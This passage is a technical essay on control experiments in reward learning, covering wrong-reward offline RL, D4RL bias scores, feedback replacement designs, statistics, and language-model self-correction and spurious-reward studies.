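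### Two conditions

Li and colleagues prove a theorem that covers more general cases. It assumes that the dataset includes the states and actions that the best policy would visit, along with some technical conditions. An offline agent trained on a wrong reward then performs almost as well as the best policy, and rarely leaves the recorded states, if two conditions hold:

- The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic.
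- The data have a "positive bias", meaning that policies which stay among the recorded states and do well under the wrong reward also do well under the true one.

The formal version bounds the loss in true return:

best return − learned policy's return ≤ ε + O(ι)

Here ε measures how far the data fall short of a perfect positive bias, and ι is an error that shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

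Recordings of an optimal expert meet the second condition, because the only way to stay among the recorded states is to behave like the expert. Recordings of poor behaviour can also meet it if the longer ones are better, a property Li and colleagues call length bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not address the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays among the recorded states.

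### Results on simulated robots

The main tests used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The table shows results for ATAC, one of the two strongly pessimistic algorithms tested. A score of about 100 matches an expert. "Random" recordings come from an untrained policy and "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains the varied experience collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert recordings.

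| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | True reward, final transitions removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | not applicable | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

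On the medium Hopper data, agents trained with any of the wrong rewards did better than those trained with the true one. The reversed reward penalises the robot for staying up and moving forward, but the robot stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps and hopped forward at close to expert level. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average. A person giving this agent feedback to get the opposite behaviour would have had little influence on it.

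The effect weakened on the medium-replay data, whose recordings show many ways of staying up, so the agent needed the reward to choose between them. On HalfCheetah, episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. With wrong rewards, agents on most HalfCheetah datasets at best roughly matched the recorded behaviour or a policy that copied it, and on the medium-expert data ATAC did worse than both. The exception was the expert data, where staying close to the recordings is enough to do well.

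The true reward may also have influenced these experiments through the choice of settings. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four combinations of settings that affect pessimism and kept the one with the highest true score. They then reported ten new training runs with those settings. The agents trained on wrong rewards therefore had some help from the true reward, and the paper does not measure how much. This help is unlikely to account for the whole effect, since choosing among four settings provides at most two bits of information.

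### Removing the recorded falls

For the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the terminal transitions, the steps on which the robot falls. This can strengthen the effect. If a dataset marks a fall as a termination, the algorithm treats it as entry into an absorbing state, so falling becomes a way to stay within the recorded data forever. Without the falls, the recordings stop, and a pessimistic agent avoids the states where they stop.

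The deletion also means that the wrong-reward runs differ from the ordinary true-reward runs in both reward and data. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues report runs in an appendix with the true reward and no terminal transitions. They conclude that the deletion made little difference to ATAC and PSPI, the other strongly pessimistic algorithm. This holds for most datasets, but on the random Hopper data, ATAC's score with the true reward rose from 5.6 to 18.8 after the deletion. Most of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards on that dataset therefore comes from deleting the falls.

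CQL, a popular offline algorithm, did badly with wrong rewards, but this is poor evidence that it needs the right one. On the medium Walker2d data, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the three wrong ones. However, it scored only 2.1 with the true reward and no terminal transitions. Li and colleagues suspect that deleting these transitions made its training unstable.

They did not report results for the remaining combination, wrong rewards with the terminal transitions left in, so someone using the unmodified datasets can't assume the effect would be the same size.

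### When recordings end at success

Length bias can also arise in tasks with a goal, where good episodes are short. Li and colleagues tested this on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, they recorded 10 episodes of a hand-written controller and 100 of the same controller with random noise added. They tested the trained agents on 50 new goal positions.

The original benchmark runs every episode for 500 steps, so it generally has no length bias. Li and colleagues added one by ending episodes at success and marking the last state as terminal. The algorithm then treats the goal as a state where the agent can stay forever, while failed recordings stop at the time limit with nothing after them. The table gives ATAC's success rates on four of the tasks.

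| Task | Copying the recordings | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 58% | 82% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Reach a point | 59% | 86% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Push an object | 19% | 48% | 48% | 34% | 27% |
| Open a drawer | 88% | 72% | 35% | 41% | 69% |

The random and reversed rewards were never negative, so failing for 500 steps usually earned far more than finishing early. Agents trained on these rewards still completed the first three tasks more often than agents that copied the recordings. The drawer task was an exception, though ATAC did worse than copying there even with the true reward. Li and colleagues added the end signal themselves, so these results show what such a signal can do and do not reveal a flaw in the original benchmark.

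### Scoring a dataset for bias

Li and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's bias by training an algorithm on all three wrong rewards and using the lowest of the three true returns:

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − lowest return, 0)

J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If J* is 100, ATAC's results give a score of about 12 for the medium Hopper data, where the lowest return was 91.5. They give a score of about 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah data, where the lowest return was 41.0. The score is infinite if all three agents reach J*.

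A high score is convincing because it uses the lowest return, but a strong effect can still produce a low score. The medium-replay Hopper data score only about 1.9, even though an agent trained on them with zero reward earned 65.7, compared with an average of 15.0 in the recordings. The score also depends on the algorithm, so researchers should compute it with the one they plan to use.

Later work on preference learning has used these results to choose datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the three wrong-reward runs on its own datasets, because a dataset that allows high performance with wrong rewards is unsuitable for testing preference learning. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL for most of its evaluation, citing the survival instinct, and mainly uses recordings of agents that explored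 without a task reward.

Other researchers still use D4RL, but their results can be hard to interpret. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares reward models that differ markedly in how well they predict preferences, and finds that they lead to similarly good policies across 12 D4RL tasks. The paper attributes this to the known problem that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Biased data would produce the same pattern, because when the recordings largely determine the policy, changing the reward has little effect on it. Training on the three wrong rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

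## Control runs that show what the feedback contributed

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and researchers can do the same with human feedback. A control run is identical to the main training run, except that the experimenter replaces the feedback with something uninformative or wrong. It serves the same purpose as Pfungst's trials in which nobody present knew the answer. If the agent still performs well, its guidance must have come from something other than the feedback.

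### What to put in place of the feedback

The experimenter can replace either the labels or the reward model's output. Replacing the labels lets the reward model train as usual, so the control includes anything the reward model contributes by itself. Replacing the output is simpler and takes less compute, because the policy trains directly on numbers that the experimenter chose. Shuffled and inverted labels replace the original labels, while the other substitutes normally replace the reward model's output.

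| Replacement | What it destroys | What it preserves | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | All reward | The learner's own tendencies, stored data, any bonus for varied actions | The agent would do this without any reward |
| A constant, once positive and once negative | Differences between steps | The incentive to prolong or end an episode | Episode endings teach the task |
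| Random values | The link between reward and behaviour | The reward's average and spread | The learner only needs some varying signal |
| Shuffled labels | The link between a label and its two clips | The number of labels, the share of ties, the reward model's training | Training a reward model helps whatever the labellers choose |
| Inverted labels | The direction of the preferences | All the information in them | Something else decides the direction |

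Each replacement can go wrong in practice. Many programs rescale rewards before the policy receives them. Subtracting the average, as Christiano and colleagues did, turns every constant into zero, so a constant has to be substituted after that step. Random values between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so over many steps they act much like a positive constant and can reward an agent for staying alive. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 avoid this. The program should also draw a new number at every step, because a fixed random number for each state gives the agent a definite but arbitrary goal.

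Shuffling the labels doesn't work as a control when they are all the same. In the code behind *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, the preferred clip always comes second, so every label is 1 and a run with shuffled labels would repeat the main run. Before shuffling, the experimenter has to swap the two clips in a random half of the pairs and change those pairs' labels to match.

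Inverted labels are the most demanding test, because they are as informative as correct ones. An agent that learns from them should do the opposite of the task. A related test is to teach two opposite tasks in the same environment. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did this with 1,000 recordings of a cart and pole under random pushes, each 200 steps long. The agent learned to swing the pole clockwise from one set of preferences and counter-clockwise from another. It moved clockwise for 128 of 200 steps in the first case and counter-clockwise for 190 in the second, compared with 71 and 72 in the recordings. A hidden channel could have favoured one direction, which might explain the gap between 128 and 190, but it could not have produced both results.

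Many papers already include a partial inverted-label run, because they test their method with some mistaken labels. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* flips each label with a probability of up to 30%. On a lever-pulling task, its method did better with 30% of the labels flipped than a simpler method did with none flipped. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports policy scores at several rates of mistaken labels on D4RL, the collection of recordings where Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards often work.

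If performance barely falls as more labels are flipped, the method may be robust to errors, or the labels may not matter much. Testing higher flip rates would distinguish these explanations. Labels are random at a flip rate of 50% and fully inverted at 100%, so an agent that depends on them should fall to the level of the other controls at 50% and start doing the opposite of the task beyond that. Stopping at 30% leaves the question open, because a label with a 30% chance of being wrong still carries about 0.12 bits of information, and a few hundred such labels can add up to a clear preference.

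Replacement feedback can also be worse than no feedback. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a driving agent learns to prefer some actions over others. The agent failed the benchmark when the researchers replaced the preferred actions with random ones, and also when they replaced the rejected actions. The first result shows that the agent acted on its feedback. But an agent that learns to prefer random driving may do worse than one that receives no preferences, so the result does not show how well the agent would drive without them.

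### Shin and colleagues' test of standard datasets

Before testing their method of learning from comparisons, Shin and colleagues checked which D4RL datasets could be used to test it. They trained policies on each dataset with the true reward, with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. "Random policy" is the score of an agent that acts at random.

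| Dataset | Random policy | Zero | Constant | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| HalfCheetah, random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4% |
| Hopper, random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper, medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0.0% |

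The last column measures how much performance suffers without an informative reward:

degradation = max(G − best, 0) / (G − worst) × 100%

G is the score with the true reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the other three scores. For Maze2D-Umaze, where a ball has to travel through a small maze to a target, this gives

(104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9 / 54.9 = 87.2%

The published figure is 87.3%, and rounding explains the difference. On the medium Hopper data, training with the constant reward scored higher than training with the true reward, so G − best is 1152.1 − 1192.8, or −40.7. The formula replaces negative values with zero, so the degradation is 0%.

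Shin and colleagues then trained reward models on comparisons from a synthetic oracle. They reported the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Their best method for choosing comparisons scored 93.5 on Maze2D-Umaze and 93.6 on the medium Hopper data, which looks like equal success. Putting the controls on the same scale shows how different the two results are. For the constant reward on Hopper, the calculation is

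(1192.8 − 18.3) / (1152.1 − 18.3) × 100 = 103.6

| Dataset | Zero | Constant | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 10.0 | 12.8 | 93.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.4 | 103.6 | 93.6 |

In the maze, the comparisons account for about 80 of the 93.5 points. On Hopper, the agent would have done at least as well with the same reward at every step, so its score of 93.6 is not evidence that the comparisons helped. Nor does the 10-point gap between the learned and constant rewards show that they did harm, since with three runs per score it may be noise. Shin and colleagues recognised this problem and based their main evaluation on datasets with a large degradation.

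The 2023 paper sets the threshold at 20%. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), used 25%. The choice matters for the random HalfCheetah data, which the 2023 paper includes. The dataset's degradation, calculated from rounded scores, is 19.98%, which is right at the newer threshold and would fail the older one. Reporting the percentage lets readers apply their own threshold.

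### Why zero and constant rewards can disagree

On the random Hopper data, the learned reward scored 86.7, and the two controls, a zero reward and a constant reward, scored 10.3 and 106.2. A researcher who ran only the zero control would conclude that the comparisons added 76 points. But the constant control outscored the learned reward, which suggests that the comparisons contributed nothing.

The explanation lies in the learning algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR). It copies actions from the recordings but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. The weight of an action is

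exp((R − V) / β)

where R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V is the average return from that state, and β is a constant that controls how selective the algorithm is. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero and every action gets a weight of 1. As Shin and colleagues point out, the algorithm then simply copies the recordings.

With a constant reward, R depends on how long the recording continues. Suppose a robot stays up for 100 more steps after one action and falls 20 steps after a different one. If both actions occur equally often and every step gives a reward of 1, then V is 60. With β at 20, the first action gets a weight of exp(2), or 7.4, and the second gets exp(−2), or 0.14. The algorithm copies the first action about 55 times as strongly, although the reward was the same at every step. A reward of −1 reverses the weights, but the information still comes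 from where the recordings end.

The published scores fit this explanation. The constant beat zero on all five Hopper datasets, where the robot can fall and end the episode, but only on three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where episodes have a fixed length.

The zero control is therefore a weak test for this kind of learner. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* follows Shin and colleagues in including a zero-reward run and a true-reward run for each of its 12 tasks. On most tasks, policies trained on the learned rewards performed between these two runs. That makes biased data less likely to explain the paper's finding that better reward models did not lead to better policies. But the paper's algorithm also trains its policy with advantage-weighted regression, so with zero reward it should again do little more than copy the recordings. A constant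 positive reward would be a harder test on the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, because those robots can fall.

### When accurate feedback contributes nothing

A control can also show that accurate feedback had no effect or did harm. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies a simulated robot arm that starts from a policy cloned from recordings, then searches for better plans using a scorer trained on preferences. The controls are the cloned policy alone and a version that averages the candidate plans without using the scorer.

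In one experiment, the scorer learned to judge drawer-opening from 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers. When the search relied on the scorer only slightly, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. Uniform averaging did equally well, so these runs don't show that the human preferences helped. When the search relied on the scorer more heavily, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Poor labelling doesn't explain this failure, because the human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the labellers chose a winner.

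Preferences did help on another task, opening a window. The return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of the number of labels. On a button-pressing task, search made no difference. Reporting only the window task, or leaving out the two controls, would have misrepresented what the preferences contributed.

### Crossing the feedback with the channel

Replacing the feedback shows what it contributes while the hidden channel is open. The contribution may differ once the channel is closed, so a full experiment needs four groups of runs. The scores in this table are invented.

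| | Channel open | Channel closed |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | 900 | 500 |
| Void feedback | 600 | 50 |

Feedback adds 300 points when the channel is open and 450 when it is closed. The channel adds 400 points when the feedback is real and 550 when it is void. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of feedback, 300 − 450 = −150. It is negative here because the two sources overlap. If episodes end when a robot falls, for example, the agent can learn to stay upright from either the endings or the labellers, so it gains less from one source when it already has the other.

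We therefore can't attribute a single fixed share of the 900 points to the feedback. The agent with both sources scores 850 more than the agent with neither. The feedback accounts for 450 of those 850 points (53%) if we add it first, but 300 (35%) if we add it second. Averaging the two gives 44%, but that is only a convention for dividing points that either source could have supplied.

The number to report depends on the claim. The 300 is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to pay labellers for a robot that will always train with the channel open. A claim that an agent can learn the task from feedback alone should rest on the closed column, where the agent scored 500 with real feedback and 50 without it.

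An interaction can also be positive. For example, the agent might need feedback to know which of several objects to fetch, and the channel to know when it has succeeded. An upper limit on scores can by itself make the interaction negative. If the agent already succeeds 90% of the time with void feedback and the channel open, real feedback can't add more than 10 percentage points there.

A third row, for runs on the true reward, helps separate lost information from a harder task. Closing a channel may reduce the number of attempts the agent gets, which hurts learning from any reward. Suppose the true reward gives 1,000 points with the channel open and 600 with it closed. The closed score of 500 then looks much better, because feedback covers 450 of the 550 points between the void run and the true reward (82%) with the channel closed, compared with 300 of 400 (75%) with it open.

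Some recent robotics papers include several of these groups, usually as ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time. Their second source is a declared reward rather than a hidden channel, but the groups are compared in the same way. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward available before training, such as a designer's best guess, and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. Agents with both sources clearly outperformed agents that learned from preferences alone, and the method also coped with noisy or reversed initial rewards. A complete design also includes agents trained on the initial reward alone and agents with neither source.

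In *OHP-RL* (2026), a robot learning to press a bell succeeded 100% of the time with both human preferences and the environment's reward, but 34% of the time when it learned from the preferences without the reward. Part of that 66-point difference may depend on having both, so it shouldn't all be credited to the reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy trained on the environment's reward alone with one that also receives a learned human reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. That comparison shows what human feedback adds to an existing reward, but not what it could teach by itself.

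### When a control run misleads

A control run can score badly because the agent never explored enough to benefit from the hidden channel. In MountainCar, an agent can't learn from the episode ending at the top of the hill if it never gets there. Real feedback might get the car moving, after which the agent could learn the rest from the episode ending. The control's low score would then make it look as if the agent had learned everything from the feedback.

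The *Branching* task in *DERAIL* shows how severe this problem can be. The agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time, and gets a reward only at the end. Acting at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. Even with correct labels, the preference method of Christiano and colleagues did worse here than methods that learn from demonstrations, because it has to find the goal several times before it can learn much from the comparisons. Its performance improved when the researchers added a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, or made the agent act at random 10% of the time while collecting clips.

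To check for this, the experimenter can record everything the successful agent experienced and train the control agent on those recordings with a constant reward. If the control agent now learns the task, the channel was sufficient once the agent had seen the right situations, and the feedback mainly helped by leading the successful agent to them. That is still a real contribution, because the recordings would not exist without the feedback. Repeating the test with recordings from an agent that explored without any task shows whether the control agent needs this particular experience or only varied experience.

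The opposite problem is a control that scores well because of the learner's own bias. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes will balance a pole whatever reward it receives, and an offline algorithm that avoids unfamiliar states will stay close to good recordings. It makes little sense to ask whether the learner or the environment is responsible, because this is another interaction between the two: the bias produces good behaviour only when it suits the environment.

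Repeating the control with a fixed horizon shows whether episode endings affect the result. Repeating it with an algorithm that has the opposite bias, or on a pair of tasks such as EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, shows whether the result depends on the learner. For offline data, the control can be compared with an agent that copies the recordings. If the control only matches that agent, the quality of the recordings explains its score.

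Finally, real and void feedback may give the same score because the agent learns from neither. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot arm has to reach over a wall to press a button. With 500 comparisons, a standard reward model led to success in 0.3% of attempts. A control with void feedback could hardly do worse, so the gap would be close to zero, but this wouldn't show that the feedback contained no information.

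Training with the true reward on the same data tests whether the task is learnable, and here that run succeeded 56% of the time. The paper's own method, also with 500 comparisons, succeeded 64% of the time, so the comparisons contained enough information to learn the task and the standard method failed to use it. If the run with the true reward had also failed, the benchmark would have been too hard to test what the feedback contributed.

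Even a successful true-reward run can be a poor baseline. In Shin and colleagues' results, training with the true reward scored 4,096 points on the medium HalfCheetah data but only 468 on the expert data, although the expert data records better performance. A score of 100 on their scale therefore represents a weak policy on the expert data, which helps explain how a learned reward could score 176 there.

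### Equal tuning

Researchers usually put more work into their main method than into a control they expect to fail, and this can make the method look better than the control when the two are equally good. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 60, and ten combinations of settings are all equally good. The best of ten single runs, one per combination, will on average score about 92 points above the typical run by luck. If the main method is reported by its best run and the control gets one run with default settings, the control will on average appear about 92 points worse.

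The simplest solution is to choose the settings in advance and use them for every group. The *DERAIL* experiments mostly used default values, with no tuning. If tuning is necessary, each group should get the same number of trials, and the reported scores should come from fresh runs with the chosen settings. The groups also need the same number of training steps and the same rule for choosing the final policy, because picking the best-scoring policy from a noisy run is another form of tuning.

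If researchers tuned the main run by how well the reward model predicts unseen labels, they can't tune a shuffled-label control the same way, because shuffled labels are unpredictable. They could run the control twice, once with the main run's settings and once with settings chosen by the true reward. The second version gives the control an unfair advantage, so if it still fails, poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason.

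### How many runs

Training the same agent with different random seeds can produce very different scores, and three runs are too few to show how much they vary. Shin and colleagues give two averages for Maze2D-Medium, a larger maze. Choosing comparisons carefully gave an ordinary mean of 86.4, and choosing them at random gave 71.6. The interquartile means, which reduce the influence of extreme runs, were 91.4 and 90.6, so nearly all of the advantage of choosing carefully disappears.

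The two averages also reveal something about the individual runs. For three scores in increasing order, the interquartile mean is

(0.25 × lowest + middle + 0.25 × highest) / 1.5

If both figures for random comparisons (71.6 and 90.6) describe the same three runs on the same scale, the middle score must have been about 110. The highest was at least that, so the lowest was at most −4, slightly worse than an agent acting at random. Two runs would then have learned the maze at least as well as with the true reward, while the third learned nothing. Neither figure shows this split, so it is better to report every run, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does with five runs per method.

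The next table gives a rough idea of how many runs an experiment needs. It shows the margin on each side of a 95% confidence interval, in multiples of the standard deviation between runs. The calculation assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed and vary equally in every group.

| Runs per group | Difference between two groups | Interaction in a two-by-two design |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.27 | ±2.66 |
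| 5 | ±1.46 | ±1.90 |
| 10 | ±0.94 | ±1.28 |
| 15 | ±0.75 | ±1.03 |

Suppose the standard deviation in the invented two-by-two example is 100. Three runs per group would be enough to show that the feedback helps with the channel open, because the difference of 300 is larger than the margin of 227. They would not be enough to establish the interaction of −150, which has a margin of 266. With ten runs per group, the interaction's margin falls to 128 and its interval no longer includes zero.

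Scores in reinforcement learning are often far from normally distributed, as the maze example shows. *DERAIL* reports bootstrapped intervals from 15 runs, which don't assume a normal distribution. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new sample from the observed scores, with replacement, and records how much the average changes. It can't make up for missing data, though, and three scores allow only ten different samples, ignoring order. Cao and colleagues used ten runs and reported the interquartile mean and the range of the middle half of the scores.

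Each run should repeat every part of the experiment that can vary, including choosing the clips, training the reward model and training the policy. Testing one trained policy in a hundred episodes measures that policy accurately, but it still counts as one run. Training five policies on a single reward model has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure how much reward models differ.

Running several controls increases the chance that at least one comparison looks significant by luck. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* makes four comparisons in each environment and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125. An experiment that compares the main run with all five replacements would use 0.01.

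A non-significant difference does not prove that feedback contributed nothing, especially with only three runs. To support that claim, researchers should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, such as 5% of the true-reward score, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

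## The same checks applied to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When researchers test or train one on maths problems, an episode is usually a single answer to a single question. Although these episodes have no falling pole or on-screen score, someone still decides when an attempt ends, the prompt tells the model something about the task, and the model brings knowledge from earlier training that a newly initialised robot controller lacks. All three have misled researchers.

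### A stopping rule that used the answer key

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could correct their own mistakes by reviewing their answers for problems and then answering again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined two of these methods, RCI and Reflexion, and found that their reported gains depended on the answer key. After each attempt, the program compared the model's answer with the key and stopped the revisions if the answer was right.

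The improvement was credited to the model's own review, but the stopping rule also indicated whether each attempt was correct, much as the questioner's head movements signaled Clever Hans to stop tapping. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with and without this rule, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
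|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |

If revision stops once an answer matches the answer key, accuracy can't fall, because the model never changes a right answer. Any method that sometimes changes a wrong answer to a right one will then look like an improvement, even if it works by chance.

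A calculation for CommonSenseQA shows how much chance could contribute. Each question has five options. Suppose that whenever the first answer is wrong, a program picks blindly among the options not yet tried. It has a 1 in 4 chance of being right on the first retry and, if that fails, a 1 in 3 chance on the second. Its final accuracy would be

75.8 + 24.2 × (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3) = 75.8 + 12.1 = 87.9

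Blind guessing would therefore reproduce 12.1 of the 13.9 points that GPT-3.5 gained. The remaining 1.8 points may be a real improvement over guessing, since GPT-3.5 fixed about 170 of its roughly 295 wrong answers and guessing would fix about 148, give or take 9.

Guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. But the program sampled GPT-3.5's tokens at random, so a second attempt could succeed by luck even if the review didn't help. A good control would let the model answer afresh up to three times without review, stopping once an answer matched the key. Huang and colleagues don't report that run, but they report majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. With six answers per question and no key, voting scored 85.3, slightly more than reviewing with the key. The voting test used an earlier version of GPT-3.5, whose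 single answers scored 76.7.

Huang and colleagues give a separate explanation for the collapse to 41.8 on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards another option. They therefore tried a neutral request, telling the model that its answer could be correct or incorrect. With this wording, the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, went from 84.0 to 83.0 after two rounds, a difference of two questions in a sample of 200. Llama-2 still fell from 64.0 to 36.5. No wording they tried on these two models raised accuracy above its starting level.

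*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports, by contrast, that models can correct themselves if the prompt is unbiased and the program always picks the most probable token. Huang and colleagues met both conditions with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 and found no benefit. The 2024 paper covers four models and six datasets but gives no error bars, so the disagreement could be partly noise. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the stopping rule than about what current models can do.

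### Instructions that arrive with the second attempt

Huang and colleagues found another channel in a writing task, where the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts in a coherent text. The original prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear, but the review step included an instruction to identify missing concepts and add them. The model therefore had a fuller description of the task on its second attempt than on its first.

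The original study reported that the share of concepts covered rose from 44.0% to 67.0% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, it rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts. With that prompt, the first answers covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

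The control is to give both attempts the same information about the task. This adds one sentence to the prompt, and in this case it reversed the conclusion.

### Declaring the oracle

Using a checker during revision is legitimate if the claim says that one was used. A programmer who has written unit tests can let a model revise its code until the tests pass, and Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback where it exists. They objected that some papers mentioned the labels only in less prominent places, or did not make clear that the method used external feedback.

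Later work on training models to correct themselves makes this distinction more explicit. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does not assume that a checker is available at test time, so the model has to work out for itself whether it made a mistake. Besides the change in overall accuracy, the paper reports the share of problems that go from wrong to right and the share that go from right to wrong. A right-to-wrong share of exactly zero is a warning sign, because a stopping rule that uses the answer key forces that result.

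*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) properly discloses its use of an oracle. In its method, the model writes its reasoning one step at a time. If a check finds the final answer wrong, the model looks for the first faulty step and starts again from just before it. The abstract states that an oracle identified the wrong answers in the experiment behind the headline improvement of 15–31%. The comparison method, which had to find errors in ordinary unstructured reasoning, used the same oracle, so the oracle can't explain why one method did better than the other.

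They report separate results for a version in which the model checks its own answers. Across eight models and six benchmarks, it corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If p is the initial accuracy, gains and losses cancel out when

0.108 × (1 − p) = 0.039 × p

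which gives p ≈ 0.73. At those rates, a model that starts at 50% would gain about 3.5 points, while one that starts at 90% would lose about 2.4. This is only an illustration, because the rates are averages and differ between models. Samanta and colleagues also found that the models became worse at recognising correct answers as the rounds went on. They add that, in earlier work, gains from self-correction often came from sampling more answers and not from deliberate correction.

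### Random rewards that raised maths scores

Researchers now often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, the program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The reward is the declared feedback, so the obvious control is to set it by coin toss instead.

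In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control and several others on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
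| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each reward was a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with rewards assigned by coin toss. Without the coin-toss control, a researcher could have attributed the whole gain to the program's verdicts.

In the run with wrong answers, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded the model for giving that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the truth, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. This differs from inverting the labels, which would reward any wrong answer, however careless.

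Llama and OLMo models generally gained nothing from random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that train with very little supervision. These too worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on others.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may come from how researchers measured the untrained model. In an online analysis of seven papers with similar claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the reported starting scores with official or standardised ones and found that many of the reported scores were far too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Training of this kind may mostly teach the model to put its answer where the marking program looks for it.

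Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found the same problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wrapping each question in the official chat template sharply reduced the untrained model's score, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could already do without the template. The 13.8-point gain that Shao and colleagues got by rewarding any boxed answer fits this explanation too. They also found that the untrained model sometimes did much better when prompted with meaningless placeholder text.

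An experimenter can check for this with little compute by testing the untrained model with several prompts and using the best result as the starting score. Format probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because the models differ in how much they gain beyond it.

### Clipping in the training algorithm

Random rewards seem unable to push a model in any consistent direction. The algorithm in these studies, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

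advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

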